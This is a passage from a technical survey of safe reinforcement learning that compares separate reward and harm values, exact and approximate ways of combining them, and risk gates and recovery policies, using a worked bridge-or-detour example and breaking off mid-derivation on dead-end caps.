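*Reward-Punishment Reinforcement Learning with Maximum Entropy* (Wang and Uchibe, 2024) uses a maze experiment to show why the worst case can be informative. In the 9 by 9 maze, hitting a wall gave a reward of −0.1 and nothing else gave any reward. With a discount of 0.9, an agent that hits a wall forever accumulates 0.1/(1 − 0.9) = 1 point of pain. The worst-case harm value was therefore 1 next to the walls, 0.9 in a safer zone and 0.81 in the safest places. With careful behaviour assumed instead, the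 harm value was 0 everywhere, because an agent can always stop hitting walls, and the agent avoided only the wall directly in front of it.

The worst-case map steers an agent away from walls early, but its values aren't forecasts, because no sensible agent would collect a full point of pain. In a single learning run, the worst-case agent found two safe spots and stayed in them for a long time. This was a good result in an experiment with no goal reward, but a harm value with too much weight could stop a real robot in the same way.

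MaxPain and its successors usually separate reward from harm by sign, so every negative reward counts as pain. This gives the wrong result at the fork, because the robot loses 0.5 points for each ordinary step and those losses go into the pain value along with falls. The detour has nine such steps before the goal, so its pain value is 4.5. The bridge has one, plus a one-in-ten chance of losing 20.5, so its pain value is 0.5 + 2.05 = 2.55. An agent that only avoided pain would choose the bridge. The designer has to put falls in the harm value and leave the penalties for ordinary steps in the reward.

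An experiment with robots gives another reason for care. In *Improving Robot Motor Learning with Negatively Valenced Reinforcement Signals*, Navarro-Guerrero, Lowe and Wermter (2017) gave a neural network a nociceptive input, which signals potentially damaging contact. The input improved learning and reduced both task error and the harm that the robot sensed. But punishment in its usual form, as a negative reward, appeared to make every relevant measure worse.

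### Mixing two policies

Deep MaxPain, which Wang, Elfwing and Uchibe introduced in 2018, uses neural networks and combines policies instead of values. One policy favours high reward values and the other favours low harm values. The agent mixes their probabilities:

π(a | s) = m π_reward(a | s) + (1 − m) π_avoid(a | s)

With a temperature of 1, the reward policy takes the bridge 95% of the time and the pain-avoiding policy takes it 12% of the time. An equal mixture of the two takes it on 54% of trips. If a fall counts as 2,000 points instead of 20, the pain-avoiding policy never takes the bridge, but the mixture still does on 48% of trips. This is because the reward policy keeps its share of a fixed mixture however bad the harm is, whereas in a weighted sum a large enough harm value can always outweigh the reward.

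The experiments below avoid this by letting one policy control the agent completely in each state. The agent follows the reward policy if the state's reward value is larger than its harm value, and the pain-avoiding policy otherwise. At the fork, the reward value is 8 and the harm value is 2, so the agent pursues reward. It would start avoiding the bridge only if a fall counted as more than 80 points, whereas with the weighted sum it would do so above 30 points.

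In soft Deep MaxPain, the 2024 version, Wang and Uchibe replace the maximum in each update with a softer function:

M_η(Q) = (1/η) log[average over actions of exp(η Q(s, a))]

At η = 0, M_η is the average, and as η grows it approaches the maximum. With harm values of 2 and 0, the average is 1, η = 1 gives 1.43, and the maximum is 2. The designer can therefore use η to set how pessimistic the harm value should be about later actions.

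They also dealt with the shortage of painful experiences in the records of an agent that avoids pain. Soft Deep MaxPain has one store of experience for each value and assigns a step to the harm store with probability

π_pain(a | s) / (π_pain(a | s) + π_reward(a | s))

where π_pain is a policy that seeks pain. This rule looks at which policy favours an action, and ignores whether the action actually hurt. At the fork, it would put 48% of bridge crossings in the harm store but 72% of detours, because the reward policy favours the bridge even more than the pain-seeking policy does.

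Wang and Uchibe tested the method in three mazes on a simulated TurtleBot3, a small wheeled robot with a camera and a laser scanner. The robot gained 5 points for reaching the goal and lost 0.5 for hitting a wall. They compared the method with Deep MaxPain and two single-value methods, an ordinary deep Q-network and soft Q-learning, which uses the softer function above. Over five trials per maze, the soft versions generally took fewer steps and had fewer collisions than the hard ones. Separate stores helped in most cases, but a single store led to fewer collisions in the largest maze, which had three rooms.

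Using separate values was not always safer. Soft Q-learning with η = 0 has only one value, but Wang and Uchibe found its collision avoidance impressive in two of the three mazes. It averages over next actions, which lowers the value of places where a careless move would hit a wall.

The two-value agents in the comparison also gave more weight to distant rewards, because they used a discount of 0.99 for reward and 0.9 for harm, while the single-value agents used 0.9 for everything. A goal 50 steps away is worth about 3 points with a discount of 0.99 and 0.03 with a discount of 0.9. Some of the two-value agents' advantage in finding short paths may come from this setting, which a single-value agent could have used too. Wang and Uchibe note that the methods' relative performance was sensitive to such settings, and they selected the best η for each method and maze.

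### Letting each policy influence the other

In Deep MaxPain, the two values meet only when the agent chooses an action. Wang and Uchibe (2026), in *Regularized Reward-Punishment Reinforcement Learning*, let them affect each other during learning. Each policy pays a cost for differing from the other, which gives

π_reward(a | s) ∝ π_avoid(a | s) exp(η Q_reward(s, a))

At the fork with η = 1, the pain-avoiding policy's 12% for the bridge becomes 73% after this multiplication. A softmax over reward minus harm, 6 against 5, gives the same 73%, so for a single choice the new rule adds nothing to the weighted sum. The difference lies in how earlier states learn. The reward target for a step that leads to the fork uses

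(1/η) log[Σ π_avoid(a | fork) exp(η Q_reward(fork, a))]

which is 6.19 instead of the maximum of 8. The agent discounts a reward that it could reach only by a route the pain-avoiding policy advises against, and it does so before it gets to the fork.

The two policies can also make each other certain too early. In the full algorithm, the pain-avoiding policy is in turn a multiple of the reward policy. With the values at the fork held fixed, each round of updates multiplies the odds of the bridge by e^(3 − 2), or about 2.7. After five rounds the odds have grown 148-fold, although the agent has learned nothing new. Wang and Uchibe saw this overconfidence early in training, when it kept information about pain from spreading. To counter it, they mix each policy with a uniform one before the other policy uses it. In grid worlds, a uniform share of 0.3 to 0.6 gave the best balance of speed and safety.

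Wang and Uchibe tested the new method on the same kinds of robot maze as in 2024. Its collision rates were more stable than those of soft Deep MaxPain and its paths were similar in length, though it learned slightly more slowly at first. The ordinary deep Q-network had the longest paths and the most collisions. These results come from five runs and appear only as graphs. Wang and Uchibe tuned the new method for this study but took the other methods' settings from earlier work.

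It isn't clear that the coupling caused the improvement. The best setting was η = 1,000 with a uniform share of 0.6. If the robot has five possible movements, as in 2024, each movement has a probability of at least 0.12 in the mixed policy. The coupling then lowers a reward target by at most −log(0.12)/1,000, or about 0.002 points, compared with an ordinary maximum, while the penalty for a collision is 0.5. Such small reductions can add up over many steps, but the new networks also had separate outputs for policies, which could also have caused the improvement.

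Wang and Uchibe distinguish this line of work from safe reinforcement learning, which tries to prevent failures. Their agents learn from failures, and nothing limits how many occur. That is acceptable in a simulator where a robot loses only half a point for hitting a wall.

### Why good separate values can add up to a bad choice

One step before the fork, the two values may be based on different assumptions about the agent's later choices. If the agent learns each value by assuming the later choices that are best for that value alone, it calculates the reward value of walking to the fork as if it will take the bridge, and the harm value as if it will take the detour. The sum then combines the bridge's reward with the detour's safety, although no route has both.

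| Estimated value of walking to the fork | Fall counts as 20 | Fall counts as 40 |
|---|---|---|
| Best-case reward minus best-case harm | 7.5 | 7.5 |
| Best-case reward minus worst-case harm | 5.5 | 3.5 |
| What the best route actually gives | 5.5 | 4.5 |

Suppose the agent could turn off before the fork and safely reach a smaller goal worth 6.5 points. If a fall counts as 20, the first estimate leads it to the fork instead, where the best it can get is 5.5. MaxPain's combination of best-case reward and worst-case harm errs in the opposite direction. If a fall counts as 40, it undervalues the fork by one point because it leaves out the option of taking the detour. The true value always lies between the two estimates or equals one of them.

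*Composing the value signal for dopamine-mediated learning* (Mahajan and Seymour, 2025) gives an example with two kinds of juice. The left path leads to the most of one juice and the right path to the most of the other. With equal weights, the best possible totals are 3.5 on the left and 4.5 on the right. But when the agent learns each juice's value by ordinary Q-learning and adds the two, it values both paths at 5, so it chooses between them at random whatever the temperature.

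### One policy for all the values

The agent can avoid this error if every value describes the same later behaviour. Russell and Zimdars (2003), in *Q-Decomposition for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, give each reward component to a separate learner. An arbitrator adds up the learners' values and picks the action with the largest total. Each learner i then updates with

δ_i = r_i + γ Q_i(s′, a′) − Q_i(s, a)

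where a′ is the action that the arbitrator actually picks next, even if learner i would have preferred another. This update is called Sarsa, after the sequence of state, action, reward, state and action that it uses. Russell and Zimdars show that the combined policy becomes optimal with Sarsa but not with separate Q-learning. In the same year, Sprague and Ballard published a similar method, modular Sarsa(0).

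This works because the errors δ_i sum to exactly the error that a single value function would have for the summed reward. On the way to the fork, an agent that will take the bridge learns a reward value of 7.5 and a harm value of 2, and their difference, 5.5, is correct.

An agent can also learn from actions other than the ones it takes. In *A Closer Look at Reward Decomposition for High-Level Robotic Explanations* (2023), the update for each value uses the next action with the highest total, so the sum of the values behaves like ordinary Q-learning on the combined reward. *Sequence Compression Speeds Up Credit Assignment in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) instead averages over the next actions, weighting each by its probability under the policy based on the total. If the agent explores at random some of the time, every value reflects that exploration.

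These remedies make the sum accurate by removing much of what made separate learning different. If the learning rates and discounts are also equal, the values add up to what a single value with a penalty would have learned. The designer can still inspect the two values separately and change their weights, but the agent is no more cautious than one that learned the single value, because MaxPain's caution comes from the inconsistency that these methods remove.

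A shared policy also makes the values depend on the agent's current priorities. Suppose the agent usually avoids harm but gives more weight to reward when a delivery is urgent. During cautious periods it takes the detour, so the reward value of walking to the fork falls from 7.5 towards 4.5. When the next urgent delivery comes, the agent starts with the lower value and may turn away from the fork. In Mahajan and Seymour's juice task, Sarsa had this problem each time the preferred juice changed, because its estimate for one juice became wrong while the agent pursued the other.

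Some designers have the agent learn a separate value for each hazard and combine them inexactly, using either their sum or the lowest value. The lowest value reflects only the most threatening hazard. *Decomposition Methods with Deep Corrections for Reinforcement Learning* (2018) notes that these methods are not guaranteed to be optimal, although adding separately learned values has often worked well in practice.

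### An exact way to combine values

Mahajan and Seymour propose a method that lets the agent learn each value independently and still combine them exactly, at least in a restricted class of problems. They developed it as a theory of dopamine, a chemical that carries learning signals in the brain. The agent has a default policy π_d and pays a cost whenever its behaviour departs from it. It maximises

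E[Σ γ^k (r − τ KL(π ‖ π_d))]

where KL(π ‖ π_d) = Σ π(a | s) log(π(a | s)/π_d(a | s)) is zero when the two policies agree and grows as they diverge. The best policy under this objective is

π(a | s) ∝ π_d(a | s) exp(Q(s, a)/τ)

With a fall penalty of 20, the bridge is worth 6 and the detour 5. If τ = 1 and the default policy picks each route half the time, the agent takes the bridge on 73% of trips. If the default policy takes the detour 95% of the time, the agent takes the bridge on only 12.5% of trips. A cautious default policy can therefore keep an agent careful while its values are still unreliable.

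The value of a state becomes V(s) = τ log[Σ π_d(a | s) exp(Q(s, a)/τ)], a soft maximum. Unlike in ordinary Q-learning, the update then assumes the same partly random behaviour that the agent actually shows. Without discounting, and with a single possible next state s′ for each action, the best values satisfy

exp(Q(s, a)/τ) = exp(r/τ) × Σ π_d(a′ | s′) exp(Q(s′, a′)/τ)

This equation is linear in exp(Q/τ), which is where the name linear reinforcement learning comes from. If an agent has solved several tasks with values Q_i, a weighted average of the exponentials solves a combined task:

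Q_c(s, a) = τ log[Σ w_i exp(Q_i(s, a)/τ)]

The weights w_i are nonnegative and add up to 1. The combined task's reward must be r_c = τ log[Σ w_i exp(r_i/τ)]. The result goes back to work by Todorov.

Mahajan and Seymour state the theorem for rewards that can differ on any step and with a discounted objective, but the algebra requires all the tasks to share the same transitions, default policy and rewards along the way, and to differ only in the reward at the end. The equation also fails with discounting, which raises the sum to the power γ, and with random outcomes, unless the agent can give up reward to change their odds. A robot on the bridge can't give up reward to make a fall less likely, so the equation doesn't hold for the bridge.

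The soft maximum is also a poor way to make harm count against an action, because the lower of the two values barely affects the result. At the fork, the bridge has a reward value of 8 and harm entered as −2, while the detour has 5 and 0. With τ = 1 and equal weights, the bridge gets 7.31 and the detour 4.31, a gap almost exactly equal to the 3-point difference in reward. The bridge would still get 7.31 if a fall counted as 1,000 points. The detour wins only if the harm weight is above 0.9996.

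Mahajan and Seymour argue that separate channels prevent rewards from overriding threats. This is true of the values the agent stores, but with this formula rewards can still override threats when the agent chooses an action. They acknowledge that the soft maximum pursues a different objective from a weighted sum, and that it can fit human behaviour poorly when people are told to maximise a weighted sum. They also describe a version that adds the values. It is only approximately optimal, but in the juice example it did better than adding ordinary Q-values. This version is the relevant one for a designer who wants to subtract harm from reward.

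### Changing goals, threat and retreat

The main practical benefit in their simulations is that the values remain stable when priorities change. In a grid world with four rooms, an agent had to reach one of three goals, which changed every 1,000 episodes. Reaching the goal earned 5 points, and each step subtracted 0.01. Their method collected more reward than Sarsa, ordinary Q-learning with several values, and the successor representation, which stores how often the agent expects to visit each state. After a switch back to an earlier goal, the successor agent needed orders of magnitude more steps to reach it. The task contained no danger, and only one goal mattered at a time, so it tested how well the agent remembers several values more than how well it blends them.

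Another simulation models how mice respond to an unfamiliar object. They approach it, retreat and approach again, and dopamine activity in the tail of the striatum, a part of the brain, rises during the retreat but not during the approach. Mahajan and Seymour simulated this with an agent in a grid world without rewards or punishments. The agent saw a sign of threat with probability 0.9 near the object and 0.1 elsewhere, and it used these signs to update a belief b that it was under threat.

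The agent had two value functions that learned from the same outcomes. One started neutral everywhere, and the other started negative around the object. The agent combined them, weighting the negative one by a belief b and the neutral one by 1 − b. As the agent came closer to the object, b rose and the agent retreated, and at a distance b fell and it approached again. Its predicted threat was high mainly during the retreat, as in the mice. With only the negative value function, the agent made fewer approaches and predicted threat during both approach and retreat.

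This gives an agent some caution before its first accident, but how well that caution works depends on the starting value, which someone, or evolution, has to supply. Because the weight changes, the agent can avoid a place at one moment and not at the next, so the blend is also more than a rescaled penalty. In the Pavlovian avoidance model of Mahajan and colleagues, the weight instead depends on how uncertain outcomes are.

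The simulation's results don't depend on exact composition. Mahajan and Seymour say that simple addition and ordinary learning rules would give the same results, and a switch without any Bayesian belief produced a similar pattern. With a soft maximum, the agent can react late. If the negative value is −5 and τ = 1, a belief of 0.9 gives a combined value of −2.2, whereas a weighted sum gives −4.5. The results show that the model reproduces the behaviour of mice, but not that it would prevent injuries, because nothing in the grid world could hurt the agent.

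Mahajan and Seymour list other limits that concern the brain. Their model learns equally from every kind of reward at all times, so it can't explain why hunger or thirst changes the learning signal itself. Some early dopamine recordings also looked more like Sarsa than their method, though the monkeys had already finished learning. The work is a preprint, and Mahajan includes it in his thesis as a response to the suboptimal choices that Pavlovian avoidance can cause.

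## Blocking risky actions and handing over to a recovery policy

When an agent combines reward and harm into one preference, enough reward can outweigh the harm. A cautious agent may then cross the bridge just because the designer raised the penalty for each step to make the agent hurry.

A hard gate rules out this exchange. The task policy, which pursues reward, proposes an action. The agent compares the action's harm value with a threshold ε and executes the action only if

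Q_risk(s, a) ≤ ε

If an action's harm value is above a threshold, the gate blocks it and a recovery policy chooses another action. With a threshold of 0.05 and no discounting, the gate blocks the bridge, which has a harm value of 0.10, and allows the detour, which has a harm value of 0. The penalty for each step doesn't affect either decision.

Below the threshold, however, harm has no effect on the choice of action. If repairs cut the bridge's failure rate to 4% of crossings, the gate would allow both routes, and a task policy that considers only reward would take the bridge on every trip. A designer who wants fewer falls than the threshold allows also has to keep a penalty for harm in the reward.

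### What the agent does instead

The simplest fallback is to draw another action from the task policy, as SQRL's filtered policy does. The agent draws several actions, discards those above the risk threshold and picks one of the rest, favouring those with higher probability under the task policy. If none passes, it takes the least risky one. Srinivasan and colleagues observed that these last-resort actions typically steadied the robot but limited the reward it could earn in the rest of the episode.

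Resampling works only if the task policy still proposes safe actions. If the policy takes the bridge 95% of the time, the probability that all ten proposals are the bridge is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. The agent then crosses because it has no safer proposal to choose. SQRL reduces this problem by also training the task policy to keep the risk of its actions below the threshold ε. It adds the term ν(ε − Q_risk(s, a)) to the policy's objective and increases the weight ν while the policy proposes actions above the threshold.

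Recovery RL instead hands control to a second policy, which searches for the action with the lowest harm value, regardless of the task. Thananjeyan and colleagues built this recovery policy in two ways. The model-free version is a neural network that outputs an action directly. In the model-based version, the agent learns to predict the next state, simulates action sequences of 5 to 15 steps, and takes the first action of the sequence with the lowest total harm value. The task policy takes over again as soon as it proposes an action that passes the gate.

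A third option is to give up the attempt and go back to the start. In *Leave no Trace*, Eysenbach, Gu and colleagues (2017) have the agent learn a reset policy alongside the task policy. The reset policy's value function estimates how well the agent could still get back to the start. If the agent is about to enter a state from which it probably couldn't get back, the reset policy takes over and returns it to the start. In their experiments, this greatly reduced how often a person had to reset the robot and also reduced the number of actions that led to irreversible states.

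| Method | What triggers the fallback | What the agent does | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQRL | Harm value above the threshold | Draws another action, or takes the least risky one | The task policy may propose nothing safe |
| Recovery RL | Harm value above the threshold | Lets the recovery policy act | The recovery policy may fail |
| Leave No Trace | Low value for the reset policy | Returns to the start | A full return can be slow or impossible |

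Thananjeyan and colleagues object that a full reset is often impractical or inefficient. An agent nine steps along the detour would need nine steps to return, losing 4.5 points, whereas a recovery policy might only have to step away from the hazard. However, a reset value can reveal trouble that nobody has labelled as harm, such as a ditch that the robot can't climb out of, though it can't reveal harm that still lets the robot return to its starting position, such as breaking a vase.

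### What the threshold limits

Srinivasan and colleagues tested the threshold on a task much like the fork. A simulated agent could cross a narrow bridge between two lava pits or take a longer way round, while random noise disturbed its movements. Over several trials, the agent consistently took the longer way with a threshold of 0.05 and the bridge with a threshold of 0.2.

The threshold therefore controls how much risk the agent takes, but a threshold of 0.2 did not mean a 20% chance of falling. The harm value used a discount factor of 0.65, so it understated the risk of later falls.

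Even without discounting, the meaning of the threshold depends on the later behaviour assumed in calculating the harm value. Suppose the agent comes to twenty forks in a row, each with a bridge that fails on 5% of crossings. If the harm value is calculated on the assumption that the agent will be as careful as possible after the current decision, every bridge has a harm value of 0.05, and a threshold of 0.05 allows all twenty crossings. If the agent makes them all, its chance of at least one fall is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%.

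To keep the total risk at 5%, the designer would have to lower the threshold to about 0.0026 at each fork. The agent could also subtract the risk it has already taken from a running budget, but after crossing one bridge it would have no budget left for the other nineteen.

The gate is also useless if the harm value is calculated on the opposite assumption, that the agent will cross every later bridge. Even the detour at the first fork then has a harm value of 1 − 0.95¹⁹, or 62%, so the gate blocks both routes.

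SQRL is meant to avoid both problems by estimating harm for the filtered policy, so that risks the gate will allow later count against the current action. Its safety proof assumes that the harm value is accurate, that the agent always has a safe action available, and that any step that can cause a failure does so with a probability above the threshold. Bridges that fail on 4% of crossings don't satisfy the last assumption at a threshold of 0.05, so the proof doesn't cover small risks that accumulate.

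Srinivasan and colleagues tuned the threshold and the discount during practice on the easier task, because tuning them by trial and error on the real task could cause accidents.

With these settings, the agent at the lava pits fell at a rate of 1% while learning. A simulated four-legged robot learning to walk faster fell about 5% of the time, and about three times as often without a harm value. A robot hand turning a cube dropped it least often with SQRL, but the same learner without a harm value learned to turn it better. Srinivasan and colleagues conclude that the gate can be too cautious on a task harder than the one it was trained on.

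### Recovery RL on simulated and real robots

The 2020 tests of Recovery RL compared a separate recovery policy with methods that train one policy for both reward and safety. Four of the six simulated tasks were navigation problems, including one in which the agent saw only camera images. The other two were block-lifting tasks, one of them with a second arm moving through the workspace. Any constraint violation ended the episode.

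Thananjeyan and colleagues compared Recovery RL with a learner that ignored safety and with five safe methods. One subtracted a fixed penalty from the reward for each violation, three penalised a high harm value in different ways, and the fifth was their own version of SQRL. All used the same basic learner, and every method with a harm value received the same recorded accidents, so those methods differed mostly in how they used the harm value.

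They scored each method by

(successes + 1) / (violations + 1)

Recovery RL did 2 to 20 times better than the next best method on this score in simulation, averaged over ten runs. With a model-based recovery policy, it beat the earlier methods on all six tasks. The model-free version also did well at navigation but much worse at lifting blocks, possibly because the model-based version plans ahead, which can compensate for errors in the harm value. The earlier methods often completed about as many tasks but had many more violations. In the task with the moving arm, Recovery RL succeeded less often than the best alternative.

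The score exaggerates differences between methods that rarely fail. With 500 successes, an agent with four violations scores 100 and an agent with none scores 501. Thananjeyan and colleagues tuned the threshold and discount for Recovery RL first and then used the same values for the other methods, which may have favoured Recovery RL. They tuned the penalty weights of the other methods separately.

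On a real surgical robot, the agent had to move an instrument's tip to within 2 mm of a target without touching 3D-printed obstacles, using only overhead images. Recovery RL scored about three times as high as the next best method. This test had three runs per method and only two competitors, the learner that ignored safety and one that penalised a high harm value. Recovery RL also beat both in a second test, where the robot had to stay out of an invisible zone.

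Thananjeyan and colleagues checked whether the recovery policy was already in control when violations happened. If it was, the harm value had detected the danger, but either it did so too late or the recovery policy failed to prevent the violation. Otherwise, the harm value had not detected the danger.

| Task | Threshold (model-free / model-based) | Violations with recovery active (model-free / model-based) |
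|---|---|---|
| Maze | 0.15 / 0.15 | 83% / 86% |
| Maze from images | 0.10 / 0.05 | 72% / 58% |
| Lifting a block | 0.25 / 0.35 | 95% / 98% |
| Lifting a block near a moving arm | 0.35 / 0.25 | 55% / 27% |
| Surgical robot | 0.05 / not tested | 0% / not tested |

They call these results encouraging because the warning could still alert a human supervisor when recovery fails. That would have helped in the first three tasks. On the surgical robot, neither this nor a better recovery policy would have prevented any violations, because they all happened while the task policy was in control.

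The threshold needed less precise tuning than a penalty weight. On the block-lifting task, Recovery RL kept violations fairly low and successes high over a range of thresholds, as long as the discount stayed fixed, while the penalty methods' results varied much more with the penalty weight. This evidence comes from a single task, and the best threshold ranged from 0.05 to 0.35 across tasks.

### Learning from actions the task policy did not choose

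When the gate replaces an action, the agent has to decide what to record. Suppose the task policy proposes crossing the bridge because it estimates that action's reward value at 8. The gate blocks the action, and the agent takes the detour and earns 5.

If the agent records the action it executed, it correctly learns that the detour earns 5. But it learns nothing about the bridge, whose value stays at 8, so the task policy will propose the bridge again on every trip. The robot is safe while the gate works, but will cross the bridge as soon as someone removes the gate.

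The agent could instead record the action that the task policy proposed. Proposing the bridge then also earns 5, because the gate blocks it and the agent takes the detour. The two routes are tied, so a softmax policy proposes each half the time. The task policy learns to avoid proposing the bridge only if being blocked reduces the reward. If the recovery policy first spends two steps backing away, proposing the bridge earns 4, and at a temperature of 1 the task policy still proposes it on 27% of trips.

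Recovery RL trains the task policy on the proposed actions, and the harm value and recovery policy on the executed ones. When Thananjeyan and colleagues trained the task policy on the executed actions instead, it rarely completed the block-lifting task. Their explanation is that the task policy can keep proposing the same unsafe actions without learning that the recovery policy acts instead.

Cai, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *GUARDIAN*, chose to record the executed action. Their system has a learner that pursues reward without restrictions and a guardian that replaces each unsafe proposal with the nearest safe action:

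a_exec = the safe action a′ with the smallest ‖a′ − a‖²

The designer supplies the rule that defines the safe set, so the system doesn't learn a harm value. When it updates the value of an action, it considers only safe actions at the next step. At the state before the fork, the agent would therefore use the detour's 5 points, which it will actually receive, and not the bridge's 8. Cai and colleagues prove that repeating these updates converges to the value of the best policy that follows the safety rule.

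But the learner still improves its policy by comparing all actions, including those it has never executed. It extrapolates the values of unsafe actions and never gets the experience to correct them, so it may keep proposing those actions indefinitely. The nearest safe action may also be a poor choice. If a robot wants to pass an obstacle slightly too close on the left, the nearest safe action is to pass a little further left, even when passing on the right is much faster.

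Cai and colleagues tested the system on 26 Atari games with 100,000 steps of interaction each. Its mean score, normalized across games, was 45% higher than that of earlier methods that combined recorded and new data. This shows that a system with a guardian can still learn quickly. It isn't clear how much of the gain comes from the guardian, because the system also uses new schedules for sampling its data.

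### When the recovery policy fails

Recording the proposed action causes a further problem for algorithms such as PPO, which learn only from the current policy's own behaviour. PPO makes actions more likely if they led to better results than expected. If a recovery policy chose some of the actions, PPO updates the task policy using results that the task policy's actions didn't produce. The standard correction divides the task policy's probability for each action by the recovery policy's, but this ratio is undefined if the recovery policy always takes the same action in a given state, because such a policy has no probability density.

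Daneshmand, Khadiv and colleagues (2026), in *SafeExplorer*, leave the recovery steps out of the policy update but still count their results. The gradient, which gives the direction in which to change the policy, becomes

∇J = E[(Σ ∇ log π(a | s)) × return]

where the sum includes only the steps that the task policy controlled, and the return covers the whole episode. This is exact for the return of the two policies acting together, because changing the task policy doesn't change what the recovery policy does in a given state. SafeExplorer has no learned harm value. Recovery starts when the robot's height and tilt are too far from a normal standing position, a limit that the designer sets by hand and that widens during training.

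Leaving out the recovery steps also keeps the task policy from learning how to recover. SafeExplorer therefore trains it to copy the recovery policy's actions, but only from successful recoveries. Daneshmand and colleagues tested the method on three simulated robots, with ten runs each. HalfCheetah runs in two dimensions, Ant has four legs, and Go1 is a model of a commercial robot dog.

| Method | Falls: HalfCheetah | Falls: Ant | Falls: Go1 | Reward: Ant |
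|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 3,899 | 37,600 | 17,458 | 259 |
| Recovery RL, adapted to PPO | 1,298 | 51,987 | 1,753 | 76 |
| CPO | 17 | 838 | 37,364 | 1,153 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 9 | 3,586 | 12,859 | 1,530 |
| SafeExplorer | 15 | 866 | 830 | 2,698 |

CPO and PPO-Lagrangian had no recovery policy. Their budget was 0.05 falls per episode, and they stayed within it on HalfCheetah but not on the other two robots. On Go1, CPO ended up with 0.96 falls per episode, about 19 times its budget.

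On Ant, the adapted Recovery RL fell more often than plain PPO, which had no protection. Ant's recovery policy was unreliable, and 8.7% of its interventions in SafeExplorer ended in a fall. At that rate, an agent that relies on ten interventions has a 60% chance of falling at least once. Daneshmand and colleagues describe a cycle in which the agent keeps entering unsafe states, recovery keeps failing, and the task policy never learns to avoid them. With still weaker recovery policies on another robot, Walker2D, the agent fell about three times as often as with PPO. Daneshmand and colleagues recommend measuring how often a recovery policy succeeds before relying on it.

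This result doesn't refute the original Recovery RL. The adapted version had no learned harm value and no recovery policy that improved during training. Daneshmand and colleagues also accept that recording the proposed action is sound for the kind of learner Thananjeyan and colleagues used.

SafeExplorer's advantage depends on whether falls from training the recovery policies are counted. The table leaves them out and gives 255, 43 and 21 times fewer falls than PPO on HalfCheetah, Ant and Go1. If all of them are counted against a single training run, the reductions shrink to 21, 2 and 2.8 times, and SafeExplorer's totals are roughly 180, 19,000 and 6,200 falls. By this count, SafeExplorer fell far more often than CPO on HalfCheetah and Ant, although it earned more reward on both. The comparison improves if several tasks share one recovery policy, or if that policy is trained in a simulator,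 where falls do no damage.

To find out what the task policy had learned by itself, Daneshmand and colleagues switched off recovery after training. On Ant, SafeExplorer still earned a reward of 3,124 with 90 falls, while PPO earned 299 with 939 falls. The adapted Recovery RL earned less than 100. On Go1, SafeExplorer did worse without recovery, which was still active on about 5% of steps at the end of training. Daneshmand and colleagues treat the recovery policy as a permanent part of the system.

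On Ant, training the task policy to copy only successful recoveries added 2,524 points of reward. Without this restriction, no version of the method reached the target reward in more than two of ten runs. A softer rule weighted each recovery action by how much it changed the predicted value, and also copied some actions from failed recoveries. It led to more falls and lower reward. This is evidence against using a soft rule to choose what the task policy imitates, but the experiment didn't test whether an agent should block risky actions outright or only make them less likely.

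### Gating several steps at once

A gate that checks only one step ahead lets the agent onto the bridge, because nothing can go wrong before the last step. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding* (Ascari, Tamassia and colleagues, 2026) instead evaluates a whole manoeuvre, called an option, before the agent starts it. Driving to the next intersection is one example of an option.

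The method, POS, starts from rules that give the probability that a single action is safe. An option is safe if all its steps are, so its safety is the expected product of these probabilities. The agent learns it from experience with

P(safe | s, o) = E[P(safe | s, a) × (β + (1 − β) P(safe | s′, o))]

where o is the option and β is the probability that it ends in the next state s′. For crossing the bridge, the product is 1 × 0.9 = 0.9. Unlike a full harm value, this estimate ignores everything after the option ends, so it can approve a safe drive to an intersection where every exit is dangerous.

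POS then multiplies the probability of choosing each option by its estimated safety and rescales the results to add up to 1. This soft gate does little against moderate risks. If the agent chooses each route at the fork half the time, the bridge's share falls only from 50% to 47% (0.45/0.95), so the agent would fall on 4.7% of trips instead of 5%. A hard gate with a threshold of 0.05 would prevent all of these falls.

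Ascari and colleagues tested POS in simulated cities with an option for each of the four directions. In the larger city, a military zone was always off limits, and pedestrians blocked the shortest route during school time. The rules were correct and the sensors had no noise, so an option that led into a pedestrian had a safety near zero, and multiplying by the estimated safety worked almost like a hard gate.

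POS had almost no violations in the larger city when the agent had learned its safety estimates before starting the task. When it learned them during the task, it had 87% fewer violations than an agent with the same options but no gate, and 83% fewer than one with an adjustable penalty. These were the only two baselines that consistently reached the goal. The penalty agent had about 770 violations per run when Ascari and colleagues tuned it, so an 83% reduction would still leave roughly 130.

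The gap arises because the gate has no effect while an untrained network gives every option the same safety estimate. Equal estimates cancel out when the agent rescales the probabilities. The agent has to learn which options are unsafe before it can avoid them. Pre-training moves this learning, and any harm it causes, to an earlier phase.

The smaller city had no military zone, but on 30% of steps the agent had to repeat its previous move, as if it couldn't brake in time. When POS learned its estimates beforehand, it had 98% fewer violations than a gate that checked one step ahead. When it learned them during the task, it had 75% fewer. All methods learned to reach the goal there, so POS didn't avoid violations by standing still. In the larger city, the one-step gate also had few violations, but its agent never learned to reach the goal.

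## Limiting actions that may lead to a dead end

A recovery policy can help only while some action can still prevent the failure. Suppose a plank gives way on one in ten bridge crossings, and the robot then slides for 20 steps before it hits the ground. It can brake or steer during the slide, but nothing it does changes the outcome. Every state in the slide is a dead end, so the robot has to avoid the plank 20 steps before any harm occurs.

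An agent usually gets no signal when it enters a dead end, and a discounted harm value gives it little warning. With a discount factor of 0.9, stepping onto the plank has a harm value of 0.10 × 0.9²⁰, or about 0.012, far below a threshold of 0.05.

In *Dead-ends and Secure Exploration in Reinforcement Learning*, Fatemi, Sharma and colleagues (2019) proposed using a separate value function to limit how often an exploring agent may choose each action, with lower limits for more dangerous actions.

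### Deriving the cap

The separate value, Q_D, uses its own reward r_D, which is −1 for a step that ends the trip badly and 0 for every other step. There is no discounting, so

Q_D(s, a) = E[r_D + max Q_D(s′, a′)]

where the value after the end of a trip is 0. The agent may choose action a with a probability of at most

π(a | s) ≤ 1 + Q_D(s, a)

A trip that ends badly has a total of −1, however long the ending takes, and any other trip has a total of 0. The expected total is therefore minus the probability of a bad ending. Because the update takes the maximum over later actions, −Q_D is the lowest probability of a bad ending that any policy can achieve after action a. This makes −Q_D an undiscounted harm value for the safest later behaviour.

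To prove that the cap works, Fatemi, Killian and colleagues (2021), in *Medical Dead-ends and Learning to Identify High-risk States and Treatments*, sort the possible next states by what they contribute to Q_D. A dead end contributes −1, because no later choice matters. An immediate bad ending also contributes −1, and a good ending contributes 0. Any other state contributes its own smallest chance of a bad ending. This gives

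−Q_D(s, a) = P_D + F_D + M_D

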